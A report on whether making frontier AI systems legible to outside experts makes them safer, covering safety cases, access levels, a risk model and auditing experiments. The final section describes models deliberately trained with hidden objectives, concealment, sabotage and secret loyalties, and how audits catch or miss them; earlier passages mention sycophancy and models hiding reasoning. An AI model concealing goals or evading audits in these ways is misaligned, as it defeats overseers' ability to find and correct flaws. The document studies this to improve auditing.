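# Does Making AI Systems Understandable to Outside Experts Make Them Safer?

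## What it means for outsiders to understand an AI system

Legibility is the extent to which an outside expert can understand an AI system's design, its training and the argument for its safety well enough to find errors in them. An outside expert is a technically able person whom the developer does not employ, such as an academic, a nonprofit evaluator, a paid auditor or a government assessor. Questions about legibility come up mostly with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the state of the art. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build these systems and keep most of the details confidential, while the systems affect users, governments and bystanders. The companies publish safety documents, some of them very long, and a few have let outside experts look at confidential evidence.

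"Well enough to find errors" is the demanding part of the definition. A reader can feel well informed by a clear document and still be unable to catch its mistakes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or enough information to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

### Design, training and safety argument

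The design is what the company built and runs, including the model's architecture, the tools it can use (such as a web browser or a code base), and safeguards such as filters that block dangerous answers. The training is how the model came to behave as it does, including the data, the rewards the developer used to reinforce some behaviours over others, and the mistakes staff made. The design does not reveal these mistakes. If a developer accidentally rewards a model for concealing its shortcuts, the finished system has the same architecture and filters as one whose training went to plan. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that information about data and methods lets auditors trace a problem back to the decision that caused it.

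The safety argument is the reasoning from a system's design, training and test results to the conclusion that it is safe enough for some use. It needs separate treatment because a company could share all its code and data without saying which harms it had considered or how much risk it was willing to accept.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides understanding a little differently, focusing on the person who decides whether to deploy a system. Under its scheme, that person must understand the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and the reasons for choosing it over the alternatives. The list doesn't include training as a separate item. An executive can perhaps manage without understanding the training, since they can ask the staff who did it, but an outsider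 has no such staff to ask.

Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internals, the numbers and mechanisms that turn an input into an output. Legibility also covers the decisions people made about the network, the documents they wrote and the mistakes they made. Readable model reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer, is one record an outsider might consult, but a developer could publish all of it and still keep the training data and the safety argument secret.

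The word "legibility" is used in different ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it more narrowly than this report does, to mean showing an AI agent's plans and intermediate steps in terms that operators and users can follow. The forum post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* applies the idea to problems, calling them legible when company leaders and policymakers can understand them. The meaning here is closer to that of *The Khipu Problem* (2026), a paper on how institutions read the records of AI systems. It describes systems that can give a persuasive reason for an action while leaving a reviewer unable to tell who authorised it.

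### From model card to safety case

Developers have four main kinds of document for explaining themselves, and each commits the company to more than the one before.

A model card is a short description of a single model, its intended uses and its test results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in 2018. Casper and colleagues use model cards as their example of high-level information, from which an auditor can learn less than from full records of training and testing.

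A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model release to report tests, risks and safeguards. Meta published an early one in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), which described how Instagram ranks posts. Meta went beyond model cards because a product combines several models with other software and human staff, so a description of one model can leave out how the whole product behaves. Meta also conceded that its systems kept changing and that a card might become outdated.

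A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument about the level of risk from its models, which the developer publishes after removing some information. The format grew out of the sabotage risk reports that Anthropic promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, and the company added the broader version to its safety policy in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July requires a report every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model. The report covers some models that only the company's own staff use, and it must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

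The same policy contains a rough test of legibility. A report counts as "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. If such a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree, Anthropic must obtain a full review from at least one outside organisation. The test is good, but the company's own officers and oversight bodies apply it. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text and can object. GovAI, a research centre, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports add transparency but still rest largely on self-reporting.

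A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In 2024, *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, and *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, applied it to frontier AI. A safety case is the most ambitious of the four because it fails if it cannot show that the system is safe enough, whereas a risk report can conclude that the danger is considerable and that the company is going ahead anyway.

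Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds. The developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases have lost a useful feature of those in nuclear power and other older industries, where engineers start the case when development starts and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Most AI safety cases instead rely on test results at release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and not merely because test planes stay in the air. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does allow for cases about training as well as deployment. But where a case covers only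 release, an outsider may follow every step of it and learn almost nothing about the training.

An older worry is "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company already planned to do. Barrett and colleagues add a newer one. The existence of a good safety case used to be evidence that somebody had understood the system, but it may no longer be, because staff are under time pressure and AI tools can produce coherent documents on request.

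### How a safety case fits together

In an invented example, a company wants an AI agent to maintain a hospital's appointment software, and its main claim is that the agent will not wrongly delete patient records. Two sub-claims support this: the agent cannot delete anything until a member of staff approves, and staff will notice a wrongful request. The evidence for the first is a test in which the agent attempted 500 deletions and the software held every one for approval. The evidence for the second is a trial in which the company planted 50 bad requests and staff refused 48. Staff approved the other two, and the company has to explain why that is tolerable.

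Then an outside expert reads the configuration files and finds a script that approves requests automatically at night, when nobody is on duty. All 500 tests ran during the day. The script is a defeater, a reason to doubt a step in a safety case. The test results are still correct, but they don't justify the step from "the software held these deletions" to "the software holds all deletions", which nobody had written down because it seemed obvious.

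Steps like that are why a safety case needs argument as well as evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI example in which a claim of no risk from novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

### Levels of access

The expert in the example could find the script only because the company let someone open the configuration files. Casper and colleagues sorted such permissions into types, using terms from software testing. Later proposals extend their list up to the embedded assessor, an outside expert who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee.

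| Access | What the outsider can use | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public reader | Published documents and the released product | Redacted material, internal records, unreleased models |
| Black-box | The model's outputs for any input the outsider sends | Weights, training data, internal records |
| Grey-box | Some internals as well, such as the probability of each possible next word | Most of the network, and the records of its training |
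| White-box | The whole network, including its weights, with freedom to retrain it | The reasons behind the design, unless the company supplies them |
| Outside-the-box | Code, data, documentation, internal test results | The model itself, unless the company adds access to it |
| Embedded assessor | Internal systems, staff and documents, much as an employee would | Whatever the company declines to show |

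Outside-the-box access is separate from the levels of model access, and it often matters more for legibility. Someone who had all of the hospital agent's weights but not its configuration files would have missed the night script.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to work. It reports that two outside testers, Apollo Research and AISI, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Embedded assessment, in which an outside evaluator works inside the company, gives outsiders more of all three. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first embedded assessment to March 2026, when the nonprofit evaluator METR sent a staff member to work at Anthropic for three weeks.

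Access also determines how much an expert has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks, and the auditors largely accept the company's statements at face value. Auditors at the second level spend months gathering direct evidence but still assume that the company is not deceiving them. Only the highest level could rule out serious deliberate deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither of the top two levels was yet feasible.

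### Knowing more, changing something, lowering risk

People who say that AI is safer when outsiders can understand it are usually making three claims: that outsiders learn something true they could not otherwise have known, that the developer changes something as a result, and that the risk falls.

In the hospital example, the patient records may be no safer even after outsiders learn more about the system and the developer changes it. The company might respond to the expert's finding by rewriting its claim to cover daytime use only, which would improve the document but leave the records as exposed as before. If it deleted the script instead, requests could pile up overnight, and the morning shift, facing 300 of them, might approve them all without reading them.

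Even the claim about learning is hard to establish, because an outsider may have heard only what the company wanted to say. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires the parties to fix, before the check begins, the policy at issue, the scope, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The checker must also be able to obtain the records. The paper distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness, since the hospital's approval log could be unaltered and still be missing the night approvals.

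A fourth claim is that building a system so that someone can explain it makes the system simpler and safer, even if nobody reads the explanation. For example, an engineer who tries to describe the approval process may discover that there are two and remove one.

In a twelve-week trial by Barrett and colleagues, four participants played the staff of RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. The company wanted to use an AI agent to write product code. The participants started from a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for the underlying model, and found doubts they could not resolve. In response, they limited the agent's use to one team, expanded their analysis of the system to include the development process and the robots' surroundings, and added controls. They eventually replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a decision to invest in better controls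 and more evidence.

The effort to justify the system changed its design, though only on paper, and there is no evidence yet that the new controls would work. The version they could defend had more safeguards and a wider boundary than the one they started with. This gives some support to the idea that having to explain a system leads to changes in its design, but none to the idea that it makes the system simpler.

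Evidence that outsiders know more about an AI system does not show that risk has fallen. The outsiders may have no power to make the company act. The company may fix something that was never the main danger, or hospitals may read a favourable review and trust the agent with more. Disclosure can even add risk. Meta warned in 2022 that too much detail could help attackers. Outside knowledge can also reduce risk without the developer changing anything, since a hospital that learns about the night script can protect its patients by refusing to install the agent.

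The effect of disclosure on safety is also hard to measure. The disasters that worry frontier developers most are rare or have never happened, so nobody can count them before and after a disclosure. Researchers count findings and fixes instead. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by AISI and its American counterpart that found safety issues in models before release, which the developers then addressed. These tests are evidence that outside testing changes systems, but they do not show how much danger the fixes removed.

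Each claim therefore needs its own kind of evidence. A claim that experts learn more with access needs only a comparison of what they find with and without it. A claim that access changed a system requires knowledge of the system before and after, and some reason to think the company would not have made the change anyway. A claim about risk needs failure rates, or tests close enough to real use to substitute for them. A claim that explaining a system improves it needs a comparison between teams that had to explain their work and similar teams that did not, with no outsider reading the work of either group.

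## Theory: why outside understanding might make a system safer, and why it might not

People who want AI companies to be more open mostly expect outsiders to notice problems that insiders missed. Outside understanding could also lower risk in other ways, some of which would work even if outsiders never found a problem.

### How it could work

People who build a system together tend to share assumptions, and a second reviewer from the same team will probably share them too. Brundage and colleagues point to research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep quiet about their doubts and explain warnings away. They also describe a conflict of interest, since the company that decides whether a model is safe enough is also trying to release it quickly, and may press its safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. To address both problems, a reviewer needs different assumptions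 and no profit from the launch. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* mentions an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o too eager to flatter its users. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and the article suggests that outside experts might have spotted it, although nobody can know which tests they would have run.

Having to write for a critic can also help writers see gaps in their own work. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied people who expected to have to justify their views to others. If they learned this before seeing the evidence, and did not know what the audience thought, they often engaged in "preemptive self-criticism", looking for objections to their own views before anyone else could raise them. But Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, people must respect the audience, not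 know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

The wrong kind of accountability can make judgement worse. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe research in which it made people more defensive and more committed to projects they had already sunk money into. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, found that being accountable could lead them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to but not necessarily the most accurate.

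None of this research is about AI, but it suggests that timing matters. Starting a safety case before the company has settled on a design should make staff more self-critical. If they write a system card at release, when the company has already made the main decisions and staff know roughly what critics will say, they may just get better at defending those decisions.

Scrutiny can also improve a company's decisions without making anyone think more carefully. Executives have a reason to pay for a safeguard now if they expect outsiders to notice that it's missing, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies may invest in safeguards earlier if they anticipate independent review. The incentive is stronger when the company can't predict what reviewers will examine. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that a company hiding an illegal training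 run might outwit a few overstretched government auditors but would struggle to guess every analysis the public might do on its logs.

Other developers can learn from disclosed mistakes, because a safeguard that fails at one company may also be used at others. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors who work with many companies to recognise recurring failures and pass on fixes, including to developers whose models are less capable but will face the same risks later. However, the company that discloses a mistake is embarrassed while its rivals get much of the benefit, so companies will probably disclose less than would be best for everyone.

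Finally, outside understanding can make rules enforceable. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives an example in a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence. Many AI companies say they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing. Someone who sees only the finished model can't easily tell whether the developer kept its word, and several companies have reported breaking this rule by accident. If the training records were open, outsiders could check them for violations. The rule could also be vaguer, since people could see what a company did and argue about whether it violated the rule's spirit.

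### A simple model

The most direct of these effects, in which outsiders find a flaw and someone fixes it, fits in one line:

risk removed = chance that the developer missed a serious flaw × chance that outsiders find it × chance that someone then fixes it

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a serious flaw that its developer missed. Outsiders who see only the published documents have a 10% chance of finding it, and if they do, there is an 80% chance that the company fixes it. The chance that a serious flaw remains then falls by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points, from 20% to 18.4%. If deep access raises the outsiders' chance of finding the flaw to 40%, the chance that it remains falls by 6.4 points, to 13.6%. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

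| Situation | Flaw missed | Flaw found | Flaw fixed | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents alone | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 points |
| Deep access | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.4 points |
| Deep access, shared blind spots | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.32 points |
| Deep access, powerless reviewer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4 points |

Because the model multiplies its factors, one very low factor makes the result low. Reviewers who trained in the same small field as the developer's staff and use the same tests may overlook the same flaw, and hiring ten of them instead of one would barely help. A reviewer whom the company can ignore does little good, even with complete access.

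Charnock and colleagues propose escalating concerns to make a fix more likely. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, the worst concerns would be reported to a government body. The developer would also publish which recommendations it intends to adopt. But they also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. These clauses might persuade more companies to take part, but they would reduce the pressure on a company when the findings were bad.

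The chance of a fix also depends on which flaw the outsiders find. Staff can delete a bad script in an afternoon, but a flaw in the training may require the company to retrain the model at great expense. Deep access is likely to turn up more of these expensive flaws, so 0.8 may be too high for them.

Self-criticism and discipline act earlier, by lowering the chance that the developer misses a flaw. If the prospect of a deep review cuts that chance from 20% to 15%, risk falls by five percentage points before the review begins. The reviewers then remove another 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 4.8 points, for a total of 9.8. They would also find fewer flaws than if the developer had not expected a review, which is a reason not to judge a review programme only by its number of findings.

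If deep access also added a two-point chance of a leak that did as much damage as the flaw, the net benefit would fall from 6.4 points to 4.4. Deep access would still be better than documents alone as long as it added less than 4.8 points of leak risk. Complacency could also reduce the benefit. If harm rises in proportion to use, and a favourable review leads customers to use the system 47% more, the extra use cancels the whole fall from 20% to 13.6%.

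### Cotra's argument for total research transparency

Cotra's main argument is that current norms reduce the chance that outsiders find a flaw. Evaluators such as METR, she writes, have to justify in advance why each piece of information they want to share publicly is relevant to the risk. When METR sent companies questions for a report on the risk of losing control of AI, it could ask about dangers it had already thought of, such as whether models reason in an internal code instead of English, but it could not make open-ended requests, such as asking for a detailed description of the training process.

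Reviewers who must ask for specific information and show that it is relevant will, almost by definition, miss problems they don't know to ask about. Suppose a model's training included a strange reward that any competent reviewer would recognise as dangerous on sight. A reviewer who doesn't know about the reward can't ask about it. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to auditing a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors, without ever seeing the blueprints. Confidentiality makes this worse, because the few people who see the answers can't discuss them with colleagues who might notice something else.

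Cotra's ideal is "total research transparency". The AI Futures Project proposes it as the core of Plan A, an imagined deal between the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Nearly all research code, experiments and training results would become public immediately, and anyone could buy computing time to experiment on models still in training. The weights would stay secret, even from the companies' own researchers, as would customer data and some of the training data. Outsiders could examine the research without having to decide beforehand what mattered. Cotra says companies would also find it much harder to build secret loyalties into AI systems that governments and militaries depend on. The AI Futures Project also expects the race between companies to slow down, because a new algorithm gives a company little advantage if every rival can copy it immediately.

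She acknowledges that total transparency would require strong-arming the world's most powerful companies into "essentially wiping out their ...", and that the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She expects the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system built on third-party auditing, and is especially hopeful about embedded assessments. But she still thinks anything short of total transparency will make it harder to know whether to trust AI systems.

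The argument is a convincing criticism of questionnaires but a weaker case for publishing everything. The reviewer's main obstacle is having to justify each request, and a company could remove that obstacle without publishing anything. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer give evaluators any information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse and tells them that reason. An assessor embedded on those terms could browse the training records and come across the strange reward.

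Publication would still bring in many more readers, including rivals' engineers, who know the technology best and have a strong incentive to point out flaws. Having more readers matters most when a small group of evaluators would all miss the same flaw.

### Leaks to rivals and attackers

The AI Futures Project has guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak under different arrangements: about 67% with total research transparency, 47% if researchers and auditors work inside a guarded site and release filtered reports, and 14% if nobody may leave the site or send information out. The group calls these guesses very rough and says it has no security expertise. Researchers who go home from a guarded site take ideas with them, so openness should probably be compared with that level of leakage rather than with perfect secrecy. On these figures, publishing everything would leak about 20 percentage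 points more than a guarded site that releases filtered reports.

Publishing a description of a broken safeguard also helps attackers get past it. Security researchers deal with this through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it. Cryptographers go further and publish whole designs, keeping only the keys secret. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recommends a clear disclosure process for AI but describes several barriers. Many prominent AI tools have terms of service that forbid or discourage the research needed to find flaws, and some researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings.

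Companies that give evaluators confidential access can borrow protections from other industries. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work on the company's premises and devices, that the company log their activity and screen what they take away, and that evaluators wait before joining a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States already face a similar rule and must wait a year before accepting paid work from institutions they supervised. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a leak risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival. Evaluators would still remember what they learned, but the risk of leaks is a much stronger objection to publishing everything than to giving a few outsiders access.

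### Not looking for bad news

A company that has to publish bad results can avoid them by running fewer tests. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this formally, with firms that don't know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Buyers become only slightly suspicious of silent firms, because a silent firm may never have run the test.

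In an invented example, a test costs a firm 3, a good result would earn it 10, and a bad result would cost it 8 if buyers heard about it. Good and bad results are equally likely. If the law requires publication, the test brings in 1 on average, which is less than it costs, so the firm doesn't run it. If the firm can stay silent, a bad result costs it roughly nothing, so the test brings in about 5 and is worth running. Mandatory disclosure therefore gives the public a larger share of what firms know, but firms learn less because they run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society.

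The problem could be worse for AI than in the basic model, where a firm can learn how dangerous its product is but can't make it safer. An AI developer that finds a flaw in private might fix it, but it loses that chance if it never runs the test.

Polinsky and Shavell consider strict liability, under which a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers are then compensated for any harm and don't need risk information, so the disclosure rule makes no difference. This reasoning fits frontier AI badly, since many victims might not be customers and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Polinsky and Shavell also note that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if governments could perfectly regulate what firms investigate. In practice, regulators know too little to do so. American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound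 rider but not for a heavier one, and a list of required AI tests would have gaps too.

A better answer for AI may be to let outsiders run the tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the ones a company has chosen. A company can't stay ignorant of results that outsiders find, although it can still avoid research that no outsider thinks to do. The AI Futures Project accepts this as a weakness of its own plan. It worries that total transparency could produce "safety theater", in which companies avoid studying model misbehaviour because they could no longer hide the results.

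### When the measure becomes the target

Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, for years judged them mainly by how little of their donations they spent on staff and administration. Charities competed for good ratings by cutting these costs, sometimes until they had too few workers to function well. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses this case to extend fellow philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that transparency encourages people to invent presentable reasons for what they do. Nguyen thinks it can also change what they do, because experts start to choose actions they can justify to non-experts.

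The same could easily happen at an AI company. Suppose an engineer suspects that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but she has no measurements to show it. If the company's public report consists of test scores, she may spend her time improving those scores instead of investigating her suspicion.

The objection is weaker when the readers are experts. Nguyen argues that transparency is most intrusive when it is for the general public, because the public needs simplified measures. A specialist can read a messy argument and agree that a hunch deserves investigation. But specialists have favourite tests too, and a developer that knows which tests they use can train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria from this kind of gaming. The most obvious way is to keep some of the tests secret, but then the public has to trust tests it can't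 see.

### Legible and illegible risks

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, raised another objection in November 2025. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he assumes that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow a system's deployment while problems they understand remain open, but that problems they don't understand would not delay it. On that assumption, solving a well-understood, or legible, problem removes a reason to wait, so dangerous systems would arrive sooner and leave less time to solve the obscure problems. Work on legible problems could then have low or even negative value.

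His follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists some of the obscure problems. Two that seem unlikely to appear in a system card are people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before anyone relies on them for safety research.

In the simple model, suppose an outside review removes 6.4 points of risk and reassures the company enough that it releases its system six months early. If people would have used those six months to remove more than 6.4 points of risk from obscure problems, the review did harm.

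Several commenters doubted that leaders delay deployment even for problems they understand. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. If leaders don't wait, solving a legible problem doesn't speed up deployment, and Dai's objection is much weaker. But outside review is also much less useful in that case, because a company can understand a danger and deploy the system anyway.

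Dai also restates a counterargument from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that people can't solve some obscure problems until they have solved more legible ones. Making current models behave well may teach researchers what they need to know to align much more capable ones.

Dai's conclusion is more favorable to outside experts than his premise suggests. He thinks the most important work is making illegible problems legible, and ranks it above trying to solve either legible or illegible problems directly. A reviewer who is free to investigate oddities might sometimes make a problem legible, but one who works through a list of known hazards probably won't, and may give the company the reassurance Dai worries about.

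### Simplifying a system for the overseer

Developers might also damage a system to make it easier to understand. *Seeing Like a State*, by the political scientist James C. Scott (1998), gives the classic example. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to predict the revenue from their forests. In an early survey, assistants carried boxes of coloured nails through a sample plot, tagged each tree with the colour for its size, and counted the nails left over. From this the foresters could estimate the timber in the whole forest.

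The damage came from redesigning the forests to suit the counting, not from the counting itself. Foresters cleared the underbrush and planted trees of one species and age, often Norway spruce, in straight rows. The first crop was hugely profitable, but it was living off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The damage therefore became obvious only after the second planting, and a crop could take eighty years to mature. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters later put up nesting boxes to replace hollow trees and brought in ant colonies.

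Scott gives another example in Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010). French tax assessors estimated the size of a house by counting its doors and windows, so peasants built houses with as few as possible, and their health suffered for more than a century. The political theorist Jacob Levy writes in *Letters to the Editor* (2010) that Scott's planners reshape the social world, and sometimes break it, to make it more knowable. The planners often learn what they need for their own purposes, so they can easily overlook the damage.

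An AI developer could make the same mistake by training a model to write tidy reasoning for reviewers, or by replacing a strong safeguard that nobody fully understands with a weaker one that is easy to explain. The risk seems greatest for the neural network itself, because it emerges from training and nobody designed its individual parts. It seems smaller for permissions and approval steps, which people designed, and removing a redundant path there will often help.

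The officials in Scott's story also wanted revenue and ignored everything else the forest provided. An outside expert looking for errors has a reason to ask what the developer gave up for clarity.

Scott accepts that any intervention, including welfare payments to disabled people, requires some legibility. In the same Cato Unbound exchange, the economist Brad DeLong argued that states can't protect people from local disorder if they can't see those people. The danger comes from changing a system to suit its overseers, and a developer can avoid much of it by giving outsiders better records of the existing system. If the developer simplifies the model itself, good test results soon afterwards won't settle whether the change was safe, because the first crop of spruce also did very well.

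## Experiments: what auditors find when their access or their pay is changed

Real audits are a poor measure of how often outside experts find serious flaws, because nobody knows how many they missed. Researchers can instead plant a flaw themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and auditors try to identify the misbehavior without being told what it is. Researchers can then compare the success rates of auditors with different kinds of access.

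### The first auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known auditing game in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, and a model that learns to exploit those mistakes can get high scores for bad answers.

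The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing mistakes that reward models supposedly make. Then they trained it to exploit some of those mistakes and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited mistakes from the documents that it had not been trained to exploit, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just a set of habits. One symptom was recommending bottled water too often.

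Four teams looked for the model's flawed objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to trick the model into revealing the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into pieces that a person can often label.

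This result supports giving auditors deep access, but it comes from only four teams. The fourth may have been less skilled or less lucky. The other three had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which of the two mattered. The data was also unusually revealing, because it included plain-English descriptions of the mistakes the model was exploiting. A developer that rewarded concealment by accident would have no such documents, although its records might still contain the faulty reward.

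### Repeating the game with AI agents

An AI agent can replay an auditing game without remembering the answer, which people can't do. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that replayed the Marks game using chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. It found the objective in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

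The interpretability tools and the data search were key to the agent's successes, which fits the human result. But all three human teams with similar access had succeeded, so access helps a weak auditor much less. The researchers had also used the same game while developing the agent, and Anthropic warns that this may have made the success rates unrepresentative.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 flawed models for *AuditBench*, because a single one might be unusually easy or hard to audit. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, defending the dignity of inanimate objects or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.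 This scoring is generous, since a real auditor who gave a company nine wrong answers and one right one would leave it unsure which was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the network's internals. The five white-box tools, which read or altered those internals, averaged about 35%, no better than chat.

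The white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents and used the milder of two methods to stop the model confessing. The tools lowered it by almost four points where the researchers had used the stronger method. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

Extra information can hurt because auditors have to decide what to do with it. When the auditing agent could read summaries of earlier tests, it asked the model about a third as many questions and missed behaviours it would normally have found. A tool meant to make the model more honest often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between having a tool and using it well may narrow as agents improve.

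AuditBench's agent never had the training data, which may explain why its results seem to contradict those of the Marks game. The data may have been the more valuable part of what the winning human teams received. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports something similar for models with a hidden political loyalty. Black-box auditors found nothing until they knew whom the model favoured, and little even then, while a review of the training data found the suspicious examples. If this pattern holds, a company that shared its weights but kept its training records secret would be withholding the more useful of the two.

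Information about how people use a model might also make tests better. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an AI auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. A measure of how well its test conversations could pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. This made the results easier to trust, but the rate at which the models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly.

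### When questions are enough, and when summaries aren't

Black-box access can be enough if the system is simple. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict whether a stroke patient would die or become dependent on others, based on 25 facts about the patient. They made 24 flawed copies, for instance by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could only submit made-up patients and read the predictions, and nobody told it that flaws had been planted. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

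A script that the researchers wrote for the task found all 24, though they knew what kinds of flaw to look for. In their earlier study of simulated networks, an AI auditor with a calculation tool did as well with queries alone as with the weights. An auditor can map a model with 25 inputs by querying it, but can't do the same for a chatbot that accepts any text, so we can probably infer little about frontier systems from this result.

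Many of Astra's reports were also doubtful. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that the researchers could not find in the model. Success rates that count only the flaws found leave out these failed reports, but a developer that received hundreds of them would need staff to sort them and might reasonably start ignoring them.

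Auditing experiments can test for false alarms by including harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed two harmless models with three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

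The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost when the agent summarised thousands of them. System cards consist largely of summaries and averages, so an outsider who reads only those could miss something that would be obvious from the transcripts.

The test was easy because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. The auditor was also an Anthropic researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits, so the game doesn't show what an outsider would find.

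The games used different flaws and auditors, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study | Auditor | Access | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Three human teams | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| Marks and colleagues | One human team | Black-box | 0 of 1 team |
| Anthropic | One AI agent | Chat, interpretability tools, data search | 13% of runs |
| Anthropic | Many AI agents, pooled | Chat, interpretability tools, data search | 42% of runs |
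| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | Chat | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% of runs |
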